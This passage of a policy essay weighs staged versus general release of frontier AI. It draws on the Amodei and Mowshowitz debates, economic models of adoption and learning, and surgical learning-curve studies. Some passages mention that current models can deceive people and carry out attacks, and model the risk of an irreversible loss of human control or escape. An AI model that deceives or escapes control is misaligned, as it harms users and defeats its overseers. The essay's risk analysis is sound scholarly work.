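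Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense, because developers had no good use for the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if a slowdown gave them even one or two more years before models reached critical capabilities. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) lists Amodei's four uses for the time: better day-to-day operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing.

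This is an argument for learning by waiting, so it counts against premise 4 wherever laboratory study would answer the question.

The comparison with bacteria also gives considerable support to the critics of *Core views*. If the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, little of the safety experience from that period carries over to dangerous models. Amodei thinks today's models are similar enough to dangerous ones for the lessons to hold. He may be right, since they can now deceive people and carry out attacks, but people could have made the same claim about earlier models, when it was premature.

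Critics who want a pause think Amodei's slowdown is far too small. Lifland expects making the risk very small to take many years, even if AI helps with the research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares developers to people driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, who need to stop rather than slow down. He is scathing about Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. If self-improvement runs through six more generations of Claude, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits add up to 84 days. Anthropic calls the wait a small first step and an experiment, but it is far shorter than the year or two that Amodei says would help.

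Waiting also does harm. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the interviewer, John Collison, asked whether the biggest risk might be slowing down and missing out on the welfare that AI could bring. He used Amodei's figure of 10 percent annual growth. If the economy would grow by 2 percent without AI, a one-year delay leaves income about 7 percent lower in every later year. The point was personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he answered that some dangers of AI could threaten civilisation. A year's delay in finding a cure is terrible for the people who die in that year, but a catastrophe could prevent the cure from ever being found.

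The medical example is also a weak argument for general release. A hundred laboratories might find the cure using a powerful model that no one else can use.

### Fewer users, set criteria and a way back

Hamza Chaudhry, who leads work on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, told Nolan that relying on gradual rollouts could expose the real world to harmful capabilities before developers had fully reduced the danger. His objection is strongest when each model in the series is released to everyone at once.

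Suppose instead that a developer starts with 3,000 users, and that a flaw harms one user in a thousand. The trial has about a 95 percent chance of revealing the flaw, and on average it harms three people. If the developer goes straight to 100 million users, the flaw could harm 100,000 before anyone fixes it. For common flaws, the developer learns nearly as much from a small release, and far fewer people are harmed.

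Deployers' best reply is that testing can miss rare flaws. A flaw that harms one user in ten million has only a 0.03 percent chance of appearing in the trial. Vetted users also behave differently from the public, so testing conditions never quite match real use. But a developer can widen access in several steps and learn at each one. OpenAI learned much of what it knew about misuse while it still controlled who could use GPT-3. Some rare flaws will still appear only in mass use. That is a sensible way to discover a flaw that produces ten bad translations, but a developer should not learn that way about one that helps ten people make a weapon.

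Releasing in small steps is useful only if the developer is prepared to stop. Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment can be great "if and only if" developers use it partly to work out when to stop. This is easier if they decide what would make them stop before they see the results. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed an early version of such a rule, in which a model that fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause. A rule for widening access could similarly set a maximum rate of serious incidents and a minimum observation period for each step.

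The developer also has to be able to withdraw the system. Mowshowitz argues that developers can responsibly deploy closed models much more aggressively than open ones, because they have better options if something goes wrong. Even so, withdrawal gets harder with time. Rivals may copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, and businesses may come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would also cause harm. A developer that wants to keep the option of withdrawing a model should test doing so while few people would notice.

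Narrow release does leave the public less prepared, especially if training continues at full speed in private. Developers can publish test results and demonstrations, but these probably persuade fewer people than first-hand use. They can also slow development. According to Axios, Altman himself said in July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, that developers might have to pace AI to allow "enough time for society to harden".

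### People who never agreed to the risk

Chaudhry called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public", and said no other industry would be allowed to do it. Surgery is a partial counterexample, since surgeons have long tried new operations on patients with little regulation. But a patient can usually refuse the operation, and hopes to benefit from it. Somebody who loses their savings to an AI-assisted fraud may never have used the system, and Hugging Face did not volunteer to be part of OpenAI's evaluation.

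Deployers could reply that every useful technology puts bystanders at some risk. Pedestrians don't consent to each new car, and society manages the danger through licences, safety standards and courts. This is reasonable, but it relies on public rules, and a developer's promise to learn from accidents doesn't replace them. A limited release still doesn't ask bystanders for their consent, but it puts fewer of them at risk.

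Liability could make developers give more weight to the people they harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI laws. Both think liability is not enough by itself. Victims would get nothing if a careful company caused the harm, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

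### Who decides that enough has been learned

The company that profits from a release usually also decides whether it has learned enough to go ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises this conflict of interest even about Amodei's call to slow down. Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Karpf's objection doesn't depend on bad faith, because test results are often ambiguous and people who stand to gain a lot from a launch will tend to read them generously.

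The company also controls much of the evidence. Its published reports run to hundreds of pages, but Ball quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". His remedy is to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Anthropic's contract lets them publish their findings without the company's editorial control. This should make it harder to hide bad news, but the evaluators can't stop the company from releasing the model.

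Developers can answer that they understand their systems better than anyone else. In his November essay, Amodei adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Written criteria offer some protection against such lapses, though a company that writes its own criteria can relax them, as Anthropic did when it revised its scaling policy in 2026.

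A commercial motive can distort calls for caution too. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June proposals would draw accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its own dominance. His essay proposed mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and said the government should be able to block or reverse a release that failed to meet safety standards. That would take the final decision away from the company that profits. It would also require a government that can keep up, and Amodei worried in the essay that early policy efforts were at least a year behind AI's progress.

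## What the disagreement turns on: models of learning and risk

Several economists have modelled how a regulator with no stake in any AI company should decide when to put a system into use. They reach opposite conclusions because they make slightly different assumptions about learning. Their models are too simple to predict what AI will do, but they help us identify which facts should change our minds.

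### Deploying in order to find out

The simplest model favours early deployment. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if only real use can reveal the harms of AI, society should generally adopt it faster so that any harm is discovered sooner. Gans's January 2024 draft contains the mathematics.

A planner acting for society chooses how much of the economy uses AI in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit *b* per period. AI is harmful with probability *µ*, in which case full use also does damage *d* per period. The damage is larger than the benefit, so the planner would never knowingly use a harmful system. The planner values second-period results at a fraction *δ* of first-period ones. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.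 Adoption by 30 percent of the economy gives a 30 percent chance of discovery, and full adoption makes discovery certain.

Suppose the planner can withdraw AI after the first period. Full adoption is then worth *b* − *µd* on average in the first period. In the second, the planner continues only if AI has turned out to be safe, which has probability 1 − *µ*. Deployment is therefore worthwhile if

*b* − *µd* + *δ*(1 − *µ*)*b* > 0, or *µ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*).

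The draft's last denominator, *d* − *δb*, should be *d* + *δb*, which follows from the draft's own expression for the payoff.

With a benefit of 1, damage of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, a planner who could learn nothing would deploy only if the probability of harm was below 0.10. A planner who learns from use should deploy up to a probability of 1.9/10.9, or about 0.174. Between these two values, the planner who learns expects a loss in the first period and accepts it to gain information. At a probability of 0.15, for example, the expected loss in the first period is 0.5 and the discounted gain in the second is 0.765, for a total of 0.265.

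This is premise 1 in mathematical form, and it shows that a planner can be pessimistic about a system and still be right to deploy it. The result depends heavily on the last assumption, that the chance of discovery rises in strict proportion to use. Each extra user then adds the same expected loss and the same chance of discovery as the one before, so the planner should deploy to everyone or to nobody.

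### When nobody can undo the adoption

Now suppose that whoever adopts AI in the first period is stuck with it. If a share *x* adopts at first, and everyone else follows unless harm appears, the total value is

(*x* + *δ*)(*b* − *µd*) + *δµ*(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*).

The first term is this plan's value without any learning, and the second is the value of learning. If AI is harmful, the planner discovers it with probability *x*, and the discovery protects only the 1 − *x* who have not yet adopted. Learning is therefore worth most when half the economy has adopted, since the planner learns nothing if nobody adopts and has no one left to protect if everybody does.

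The best starting share is 1/2 + (*b* − *µd*) / (2*δµ*(*d* − *b*)). (The formula printed in the draft has another error here.) With the same numbers as before, full adoption is best only if the probability of harm is below 1/18.1, or about 0.055. At a probability of 0.10, half the economy should adopt. The plan is then worth about 0.20, compared with 0.81 if the planner could withdraw AI, so being unable to withdraw it removes about three quarters of the value.

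When the probability of harm is above 0.10, we also have to compare partial adoption with never adopting, which is worth zero. The draft recommends some adoption until the probability reaches about 0.141, but with these numbers partial adoption becomes worse than never adopting at about 0.118. At that point, the share of the economy that the planner should let adopt drops from about 41 percent to zero.

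Irreversibility rules out general release across most of the range where it would be justified for a reversible system, but there is still a case for learning by doing. A mildly pessimistic planner, at 0.11 for example, should still let some people adopt in order to learn, while an optimistic one should hold some people back.

### How good a test has to be

Gans also considers "lab learning", in which tests reveal harm without any adoption. Let *λ* be the probability that testing detects a harmful system before the second period. If the planner waits, tests and then deploys unless the tests find harm, the value is

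*δ*[(1 − *µ*)*b* − *µ*(1 − *λ*)(*d* − *b*)].

In the earlier reversible case, with a 0.15 probability of harm, deploying immediately is worth 0.265. Waiting is worth 0.765 if the test is perfect, about 0.52 if it catches harm 80 percent of the time, and only about 0.16 if it catches harm half the time. Waiting is better than deploying immediately once the test's chance of catching harm exceeds about 59 percent. At that threshold, the loss the planner avoids by waiting equals the expected later loss from harms the test misses.

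If adoption is irreversible, testing has to meet a lower standard. At 0.15, immediate deployment is no longer worthwhile at any scale, so testing only has to be better than doing nothing, which it is once its chance of catching harm exceeds about 0.37.

The same arithmetic applies to a small trial. Gans's assumption about discovery implies that a trial with 1 percent of users has only a 1 percent chance of revealing harm. That is far too low for common flaws, which a few thousand users will usually reveal. Because the trial's expected loss in the first period is only 0.005, it beats full deployment whenever its chance of revealing the harm exceeds about 0.59, almost exactly the threshold for a laboratory test. Premise 4 therefore fails in this example if either a test or a small trial is moderately good at revealing the harm. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans (2024) himself favoured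 more small-scale experiments to find harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

Advocates of deployment might object that two periods are too few, because a safe system would bring benefits for many years. A longer horizon strengthens the case for deploying immediately rather than never, but it does not weaken the case for testing first. If the benefits of a safe system continue indefinitely, immediate deployment is better than never deploying as long as the probability of harm is below about 0.53, compared with 0.174 with two periods. But waiting one period to test is still worthwhile if the test catches harm at least 59 percent of the time, the same threshold as before, because a planner who waits also receives the later benefits.

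A pause is useless in this model if nobody learns anything during it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, concludes that without such learning the only option is to push forward, unless one is very worried. Whether a pause would teach us anything depends on laboratories and their methods, so general support for caution cannot settle the question.

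### Learning that comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about AI simply because time passes, and conclude that it should adopt AI gradually.

In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, each sector using it has some chance of being unable to switch back. They give the example of schools, which might be unable to remove language models after learning that the models harm students. As years pass without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none is coming.

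A sector should adopt when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with a harmful technology. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a technology that has a 20 percent initial chance of being disastrous. If it is, they assume a 5 percent chance each year that the disaster occurs, and a 50 percent chance that a given sector cannot then switch back. A sector that adopts at the start therefore has a 0.5 percent chance of being trapped in its first year, the product of these three probabilities. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster lower the probability that the technology is disastrous from 20 percent to about 8 percent, and 40 years lower it to about 3 percent.

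On these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent. The better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. First, the assumed damage is proportional to the technology's power, so faster improvement also means a worse disaster. Second, when benefits grow almost as fast as people discount them, a few years of delay forfeits only a small share of the total. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

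The figures of 40 and 60 years shouldn't be taken as advice, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume the new technology starts at the same quality as the old one. In the slower case, it is only about 6 percent better after ten years, and even a small risk outweighs that gain. If the new technology started out clearly better, their formula would give an earlier adoption date.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody learns by using the technology. The risk of a disaster, and so the rate at which people learn about it, is the same whether one sector has adopted the technology or all of them have. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that early adoption might teach society about misuse or safe use, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, but also that it might increase the risk.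 Their model thus supports learning by waiting partly because it excludes learning by use. Gans's basic model supports learning by use, partly because it leaves out what people could learn by waiting.

### A limit on speed

We learn about most real technologies both by using them at greater scale and by observing them for longer. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two in one model, where a company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. Some facts may require both scale and time to discover, because a side effect of wide use may become visible only after several years. A company would learn nothing about such an effect by releasing a system to everyone for a month or by testing it in a laboratory for ten years.

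Regulating the company is difficult because it may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society from success or suffer less from failure. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive speed limit gives the best possible worst-case guarantee. The regulator uses only its own information to work out how quickly it would scale up the technology itself, and forbids the company to go faster. It then raises the limit as favourable evidence arrives.

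If the company scales up as fast as the limit allows, society gets exactly what the regulator planned. If it goes more slowly, it must expect to learn something that makes the delay worthwhile. Because the company is more willing than society to take risks, any delay that benefits the company also benefits society. The company's private knowledge therefore cannot make society worse off than under the regulator's plan. The regulator doesn't need to know what the company has learned or exactly how the company's interests differ from society's.

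A regulator could instead use taxes or a more complicated set of penalties. Some of these offer the same guarantee, but Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, only the speed limit does so without giving the regulator a reason to abandon it later. This matters in practice because companies have less reason to respect a rule if they expect the regulator to abandon it.

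A speed limit differs from a pause because it can be high where the evidence is good. Koh and Sanguanmoo think in hindsight that the 2023 open letter was premature. But the theorem does not specify what the limit should be. A regulator with bad information could set it far too high and still have the best guarantee that information allows. The result also assumes that the regulator can enforce the limit and that the company is never more cautious than society. The second assumption could fail if users receive most of the benefits of a system while its developer pays for most of the harm.

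The model gives some support to staged release, but its guarantee holds only if someone other than the developer chooses the steps. A developer that sets its own steps bases them on how much risk it is willing to take.

### The danger of standing still

These three models treat a slower rollout as a way to reduce exposure to harm. Li Gan (2026), a different economist from Joshua Gans, points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that this is true of only some risks. Gan studies an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which could come from operating a model or from advancing to a stronger one. Operating a model adds risk every month, while advancing adds risk with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes.

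Suppose that operating a company's models adds 0.01 a month to cumulative risk and that developing each of two new models adds 0.05. If the company develops both within a year, the total is 0.22, which corresponds to about a 20 percent probability of catastrophe. If it takes two years and learns nothing about safety, the total is 0.34, or about 29 percent. Developing the models adds the same risk in both cases, but on the slower schedule the company spends an extra year operating models that might escape control.

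Slowing down therefore reduces risk only if people use the time well. In Gan's model, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later risk by the same proportion. A short pause is worthwhile if

*m* × *A* > *w*,

where *m* is the fraction of later risk that a month of research removes, *A* is the cumulative risk still ahead, and *w* is the monthly risk of operating the current model. In Gan's scenario, the values at the start are about 0.086, 1.386 and 0.002. A month's pause saves about 0.119 and costs about 0.002, so it is easily worth it. At that point, research would only have to remove about 0.17 percent of later risk each month to justify the pause. Near the end of the scenario, the current model is itself dangerous and little risk lies ahead, so the same pause would do more harm than good.

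This condition also explains when to learn first and when to wait for stronger models to study. Suppose a developer can take one 12-month pause and use its research computing power for safety. If everything it learns carries over to stronger models, it should pause at the start, which reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If only half the knowledge survives until the end of development, the start is still about the best time to pause, but the reduction is 44 percentage points instead of 60. If research productivity also triples as models improve, the best time to pause is the ninth month of an 18-month development period. Amodei claims that current models are far more useful for safety research than those of 2023, but this is a reason to have waited until now only if earlier lessons would have faded. Even then, a developer cannot wait until the models it is operating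 have become too dangerous.

Gan finds that a different policy could reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. The developer would spend a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follow its original development path a year late while using all its spare computing power for more safety research. Customers would receive no service for 30 months.

Both percentages rest on assumed inputs. Gan took the 75 percent, the 18-month development period and several other judgments from the worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan also chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk to 40 percent, the figure in that example. The 8 percent figure is based on an assumed productivity of 69 percent of that level. The model therefore can't be used to show that safety research is productive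 enough to justify a pause, because that was one of its inputs. Gan says that the numbers are judgments and notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent.

Gan assumes that half of a developer's usual safety learning requires no dedicated computing power, and gives the study of deployed models as an example. In the model, this learning continues even when the developer serves no customers. If it came from customers' use, a developer that put everything into safety research would learn about 18 percent more slowly than Gan calculates. This would weaken the case for learning first only slightly, because dedicated research would still provide most of the knowledge.

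### What the models leave out

None of the four models includes a rival that responds to what a developer does. Gan comes closest by setting a fixed 12-month limit on any delay, based on an estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up. The models can therefore help us judge premises 1 to 4, but not premise 5.

Gans, like Acemoglu and Lensman, also assumes a risk-neutral planner. To such a planner, a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 is no worse than a certain loss of 10. This is reasonable for many small harms that society can compensate, but much less so for a catastrophe that makes compensation impossible. Acemoglu and Lensman note that attitudes to risk can greatly change the answer. Adding up gains and losses across society also ignores the objection that bystanders never agreed to the risk.

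Gans's model makes learning too easy, because full use always reveals harm within one period and the planner always recognises it. If full use could miss the harm, and the probability of harm is 0.15, immediate deployment is worthwhile only when use has at least a 78 percent chance of revealing the harm in time. The chance could easily be lower for rare disasters and slow social changes, or when a company collects millions of user reports but reads very few of them.

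In the models of Gans and of Acemoglu and Lensman, the planner also learns only whether a technology is harmful, and then decides whether to use it. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 was more useful, because the company learned how to change its safeguards and could keep the model in use. Gans does consider separate investments that reduce damage, such as better cybersecurity, and finds that in the reversible case they make learning through use less valuable, because a society that can cope with a harm gains less from discovering it early.

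### Four facts that decide the question

Whether developers need real-world use to learn about a system's harms depends on the harm, even for the same system. Gans argues that laboratory tests can detect the direct effects of AI but not the ways people adapt to it. For example, a social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change people's behaviour once everyone uses it. By contrast, developers can test whether a model finds security holes before releasing it. A release exposes the public to all of a system's possible harms at once, so a developer that needs real use to learn how a model affects education should still run the cybersecurity test first.

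**Whether withdrawal stops the harm.** Real systems usually lie between Gans's two extremes. In the example with a 15 percent probability of harm, suppose that a developer can withdraw the system but some of the damage continues for another period. Immediate deployment is then worthwhile only if less than about 20 percent continues. A chatbot that gives bad advice would probably meet this condition. Published model weights almost certainly would not if the harm came from misuse.

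**How much knowledge transfers.** We can extend the same example by supposing that the second period brings a new system. What the planner learned about the first system also holds for the second with some probability. Otherwise, the second has a fresh 15 percent chance of being harmful, and the planner cannot tell which is the case. If the two systems are equally powerful, deploying the first in order to learn is worthwhile only if the probability of transfer exceeds about 77 percent. If the second has five times the benefits and five times the damage, 42 percent is enough, because the planner can learn while the stakes are low. This is probably the best argument for iterative deployment. But the required probability never falls below one third, however high the later stakes. Below that point, even a clean record with the first system doesn't justify deploying the second, so deploying the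 first in order to learn isn't worthwhile.

**Who bears the harm.** Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. Companies may also adopt in the wrong order, starting with uses that are profitable for them but disastrous for others, such as disinformation that attracts people to a social media platform. One remedy Acemoglu and Lensman propose is to allow the technology first in sectors where it could do little damage and keep it out of the more dangerous ones until the risk has fallen.

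In Gans's example, a company that received all the benefit and bore half the damage would deploy at any probability of harm up to about 32 percent, although the best limit for society would be 17 percent. If the company also received only half the benefit, it would stop at 17 percent too. The bias toward deployment therefore depends on whether the company's share of the benefit exceeds its share of the damage. A company that received all the benefit and bore less than a tenth of the damage would profit from the system even after learning that it was harmful, so it would have no financial reason to withdraw it.

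## What surgeons' learning curves show

Hospitals record who operated on each patient, in what order, and how the patient did afterwards, so surgical researchers can measure how quickly people learn from using a technology rather than assume it, as economists have to. The most useful studies track injuries, returning cancers and deaths as well as how long the operation took.

### Injuries, cancers and deaths

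In the late 1980s, surgeons began to remove gallbladders by laparoscopic or "keyhole" surgery, working through small cuts with a camera and long instruments. The typical accident is an injury to the main bile duct, which a surgeon can mistake for the smaller duct they mean to cut. *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives* puts the rate of this injury below 0.2 percent in open surgery and between 0.5 and 1.5 percent in hospitals' reports from the early years of keyhole surgery. Most surgeons had learned the new method on a course of one to three days, then operated without structured supervision.

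Moore and Bennett (1995), in *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, studied 55 members of the Southern Surgeons Club, who had performed 8,839 of these operations and caused 15 bile duct injuries. Their statistical model put the risk of injury at 1.7 percent for a surgeon's first patient and 0.17 percent for the 50th. The surgeon's experience was the only factor that significantly predicted an injury. Moore and Bennett also reported that 90 percent of the injuries occurred in a surgeon's first 30 operations, although Gibbs and Auerbach, in *Learning Curves for New Procedures*, describe this figure as a prediction. All these numbers are rough because they are based on only 15 injuries. But a Belgian survey that Gibbs and Auerbach cite also found that injuries fell with experience, from 1.3 percent of operations by surgeons who had done fewer than 50 to 0.35 percent after that.

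A bile duct injury usually becomes obvious fairly soon, but a cancer that was not completely removed can take years to return. *The surgical learning curve for prostate cancer control after radical prostatectomy* (Vickers, Bianco and colleagues, 2007) covers 7,765 men whose prostates were removed in open surgery by 72 surgeons at four American academic hospitals over 16 years. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's *Outcome of Prostate Cancer Surgery Depends on the Experience of the Surgeon* gives the main results. If a man's surgeon had done 10 of these operations before, he had a 17.9 percent risk that a blood test would show the cancer returning within five years. If the surgeon had done 250, the risk was 10.7 percent. That is one extra recurrence for every 14 patients of an inexperienced surgeon. Practice beyond 250 operations made little further difference.

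Another large study examined a procedure in which doctors replace a failing aortic valve by threading a new one into the heart on a catheter. American hospitals must report every such case to a national registry, which Carroll and colleagues used to study about 43,000 procedures at 395 hospitals between 2011 and 2015, according to NEJM's summary. The American College of Cardiology's *JACC in a Flash* (2017) reports that, for an average patient, the risk of dying in hospital fell from 3.57 percent at a hospital's first case to 2.15 percent at its 400th. Bleeding fell from 9.56 to 5.08 percent and damage to blood vessels from 6.11 to 4.20 percent. Strokes also became slightly rarer, but that could have been chance. Improvement was fastest over the first 100 cases. Carroll and colleagues counted each hospital's cases rather than each doctor's, so their curve combines the doctors' skill with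 whatever the rest of the team learned.

Some new operations do more harm at first, and their benefits take decades to appear. Babies with transposition of the great arteries are born with the heart's two main arteries attached to the wrong sides. Surgeons used to redirect the blood inside the heart's upper chambers (the atrial switch), and later learned to move the arteries themselves (the arterial switch). Kiener compared the two operations in *Long-term Survival for Arterial vs. Atrial Switch in d-Transposition*. More babies died in hospital after the arterial switch, but babies who had it were significantly more likely to survive in the long term without a heart transplant. A hospital that judged the arterial switch by its early deaths might have abandoned it.

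Even the early deaths are hard to compare. *To Switch or Not To Switch?* (Rubay, de Leval and Bull, 1988) followed 100 newborns for whom doctors planned an atrial operation. Twelve died before they could have it, three of them after the first month of life. By contrast, according to *Outcomes of the arterial switch for transposition during infancy*, surgeons at Birmingham Children's Hospital aim to perform the arterial switch within two weeks of birth. Counting only deaths during and after surgery leaves out the babies who died waiting for the older, atrial operation, which makes it look safer than it was.

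The length of a learning curve also depends on what researchers measure, so a claim that an operation "takes 50 cases to learn" means little unless we know what improved. For keyhole prostate removal, *The learning curves of major laparoscopic and robotic procedures in urology* cites one study in which complications during surgery fell after 51 operations and another in which operating times levelled off after up to 80. A third study found that surgeons needed 250 operations to get past the learning curve for complications, or 700 if they had previously practised open surgery. *Learning curves in robotic and laparoscopic colorectal surgery* (Nocera, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistent definitions make it hard to compare curves in bowel surgery too.

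### How to estimate a curve

In *The surgical learning curve for laparoscopic compared to open radical prostatectomy*, Vickers, Savage and colleagues (2009) show how researchers measure a learning curve. They studied 4,702 men who had keyhole surgery to remove the prostate at seven hospitals in Europe and North America. For each man, they counted how many of these operations his surgeon had already performed. They then modeled how this number related to the time until the cancer returned, adjusting for how advanced and aggressive the cancer was. The model let the rate of improvement vary with experience. They used it to predict an average patient's five-year risk of recurrence at each level of surgeon experience.

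For keyhole surgeons, the predicted risk was 17 percent after 10 earlier operations, 16 percent after 250 and 9 percent after 750. A study that stopped at 250 operations would have found almost no learning among them, although open surgeons had made nearly all their progress by then.

Such estimates can mislead if something else changes while surgeons gain experience, such as later patients being healthier. Bernardi, Abizaid and colleagues (2024), in *Curva de Aprendizagem da Mortalidade Hospitalar da Substituição da Válvula Aórtica Transcateter*, studied 3,194 patients who received aortic valves by catheter at 25 Brazilian hospitals. In-hospital deaths fell from 8.6 percent among each hospital's first 40 patients to 3.7 percent after its 120th. But the first group's average risk of dying was 7.7 percent on a standard score, while the last group's was 5.4 percent. The equipment had also improved,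 and the share of patients receiving a newer type of valve rose from 37 to 90 percent. After adjusting for these changes, Bernardi and colleagues still found that the last group's odds of dying were little more than half the first group's. Experience therefore seems to have helped, but by less than the raw death rates suggest.

Adjustment can't always separate experience from the passage of time, because both increase together. When Vickers and colleagues added the year of treatment to their 2009 model, the effect of experience was no longer statistically significant. It became significant again once they also adjusted for whether the surgeon had previously practised open surgery. They had good reason to include that variable, because it strongly predicted the results, but the finding depends on such choices.

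A learning curve can also appear when no surgeon improves. If surgeons with bad results stop operating, only the better ones reach high case numbers, and the average rises. To check for this, Vickers and colleagues separately analyzed the five surgeons who had performed at least 250 operations. These surgeons had improved with experience, so dropouts could not explain the whole curve. But the far end of the curve depends on only these five surgeons.

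People often confuse experience, the total number of operations someone has done, with volume, the number they do in a year. *Volume-Outcome Relationship in Surgical and Cardiac Transcatheter Interventions* cites German figures from 2014 for heart valves implanted by catheter through the leg artery. At hospitals that did fewer than 50 of these procedures a year, 5.6 percent of patients died, compared with 2.4 percent at hospitals that did more than 200. The busier hospitals may have improved through practice, or doctors may have sent more patients to hospitals that were already better. Researchers can distinguish these explanations better by following the same operators over time than by comparing hospitals in a single year.

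### The operator's curve and the profession's

While an operation is new, each surgeon improves with practice, and the profession develops better instruments, safer steps and a clearer idea of which patients to refuse. A surgeon who starts ten years later benefits from those developments but still has to build skill through practice.

Suppose a pioneering surgeon's first patient has a 10 percent risk of a serious complication, and practice lowers the risk to 4 percent. If ten years of progress halves the risk at every level of experience, a latecomer starts at 5 percent and ends at 2 percent. The latecomer still has to learn, but harms half as many patients at each stage. Waiting therefore benefits everyone except the pioneers' patients, who made some of that progress possible.

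In keyhole prostate surgery, later surgeons seem to have gained very little from their predecessors' experience. Vickers and colleagues compared the surgeons who first developed the operation with a second generation who could learn it from a colleague, and found no significant difference in how often cancer returned. The year in which a surgeon started made no significant difference either. The study included only 29 surgeons, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage for the later ones, but having someone to learn from clearly did not remove the need for practice.

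Catheter valves are closer to the opposite case. Russo, McCabe and colleagues (2019), in *Case Volume and Outcomes After TAVR With Balloon-Expandable Prostheses*, analysed 61,949 balloon-expanded valves from the American registry. Across all generations of the device, hospitals improved until about their 201st case. With the newest model, Russo and colleagues found no learning curve, even at hospitals that had never used a balloon-expanded valve before. Bernardi and colleagues found that Brazilian hospitals kept improving with practice if they had done most of their early cases before 2014, when newer valves arrived. Hospitals that started later showed no significant improvement.

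A likely explanation is that the manufacturer had designed the valve so that implanting it took less skill. A surgeon removing a prostate gets less help from the equipment. Hospitals that began valve surgery later could also learn from established ones. *Avoiding the Learning Curve for Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* (Gurevich, John and colleagues, 2017) describes a new programme whose procedure times were similar to those of the experienced hospital that had helped it prepare. Practice may still matter with modern valves. The review that cites the German figures also lists a study of 113,662 American procedures from 2015 to 2017, in which hospitals with lower volumes had worse results.

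So latecomers benefit from the profession's progress but usually still have to practise. How much practice they need depends on whether the progress came from better equipment, which anyone can buy, or from skill that each operator has to acquire.

### When experience doesn't transfer

Surgery offers a close parallel to Premise 2, that knowledge from one system transfers to the next, and the evidence there is discouraging. Gibbs and Auerbach conclude that skill in one keyhole operation does not transfer to others. Surgeons needed about 15 to 20 operations to become proficient at keyhole gallbladder removal. Most surgeons who later took up a keyhole operation for acid reflux already had basic keyhole skills, but they needed another 25 to 30 operations to become proficient at it. Seniority didn't help much either. In one study they describe, senior surgeons learning keyhole gallbladder removal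 caused complications about as often as trainees did, even though the trainees had harder cases.

Experience with an older technique can hinder surgeons learning a new one. Vickers and colleagues compared prostate surgeons who had each done 100 keyhole operations. The five-year risk of cancer recurrence was 7.8 percent for patients whose surgeons had started with keyhole surgery and 20.1 percent for patients whose surgeons had previously done open surgery. The latter patients' tumours were no worse, and the difference remained among the second generation of surgeons alone. Vickers and colleagues suggest that the surgeons with open experience were interpreting the camera image using a mental picture of the anatomy from open surgery, where it looks subtly different.

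This is one comparison among 29 surgeons, and the two groups may have differed in unrecorded ways. Still, it is a reason to think transfer could be negative. A team that has spent years learning how one system fails may be slower than newcomers to notice that the next one fails differently.

Some mistakes are also hard to correct through practice. In the Belgian survey, surgeons who had done more than 100 gallbladder operations still caused bile duct injuries. Gibbs and Auerbach attribute many of these to errors of perception, in which the surgeon misreads the image on the screen. A surgeon who is confident they are cutting the correct duct has no reason to stop, however experienced they are.

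### Hospitals that learned faster

The same number of cases can also produce very different amounts of learning. In *Organizational Differences in Rates of Learning*, Pisano, Bohmer and Edmondson (2001) measured how long a new, minimally invasive method of heart surgery took in 660 patients at 16 hospitals that were adopting it. The hospitals all had strong heart surgery departments, and their teams took the same three-day course. INFORMS summarises the findings in *Teamwork Characterizes Surgical Teams That Are Faster Learners of New Procedures* (2001).

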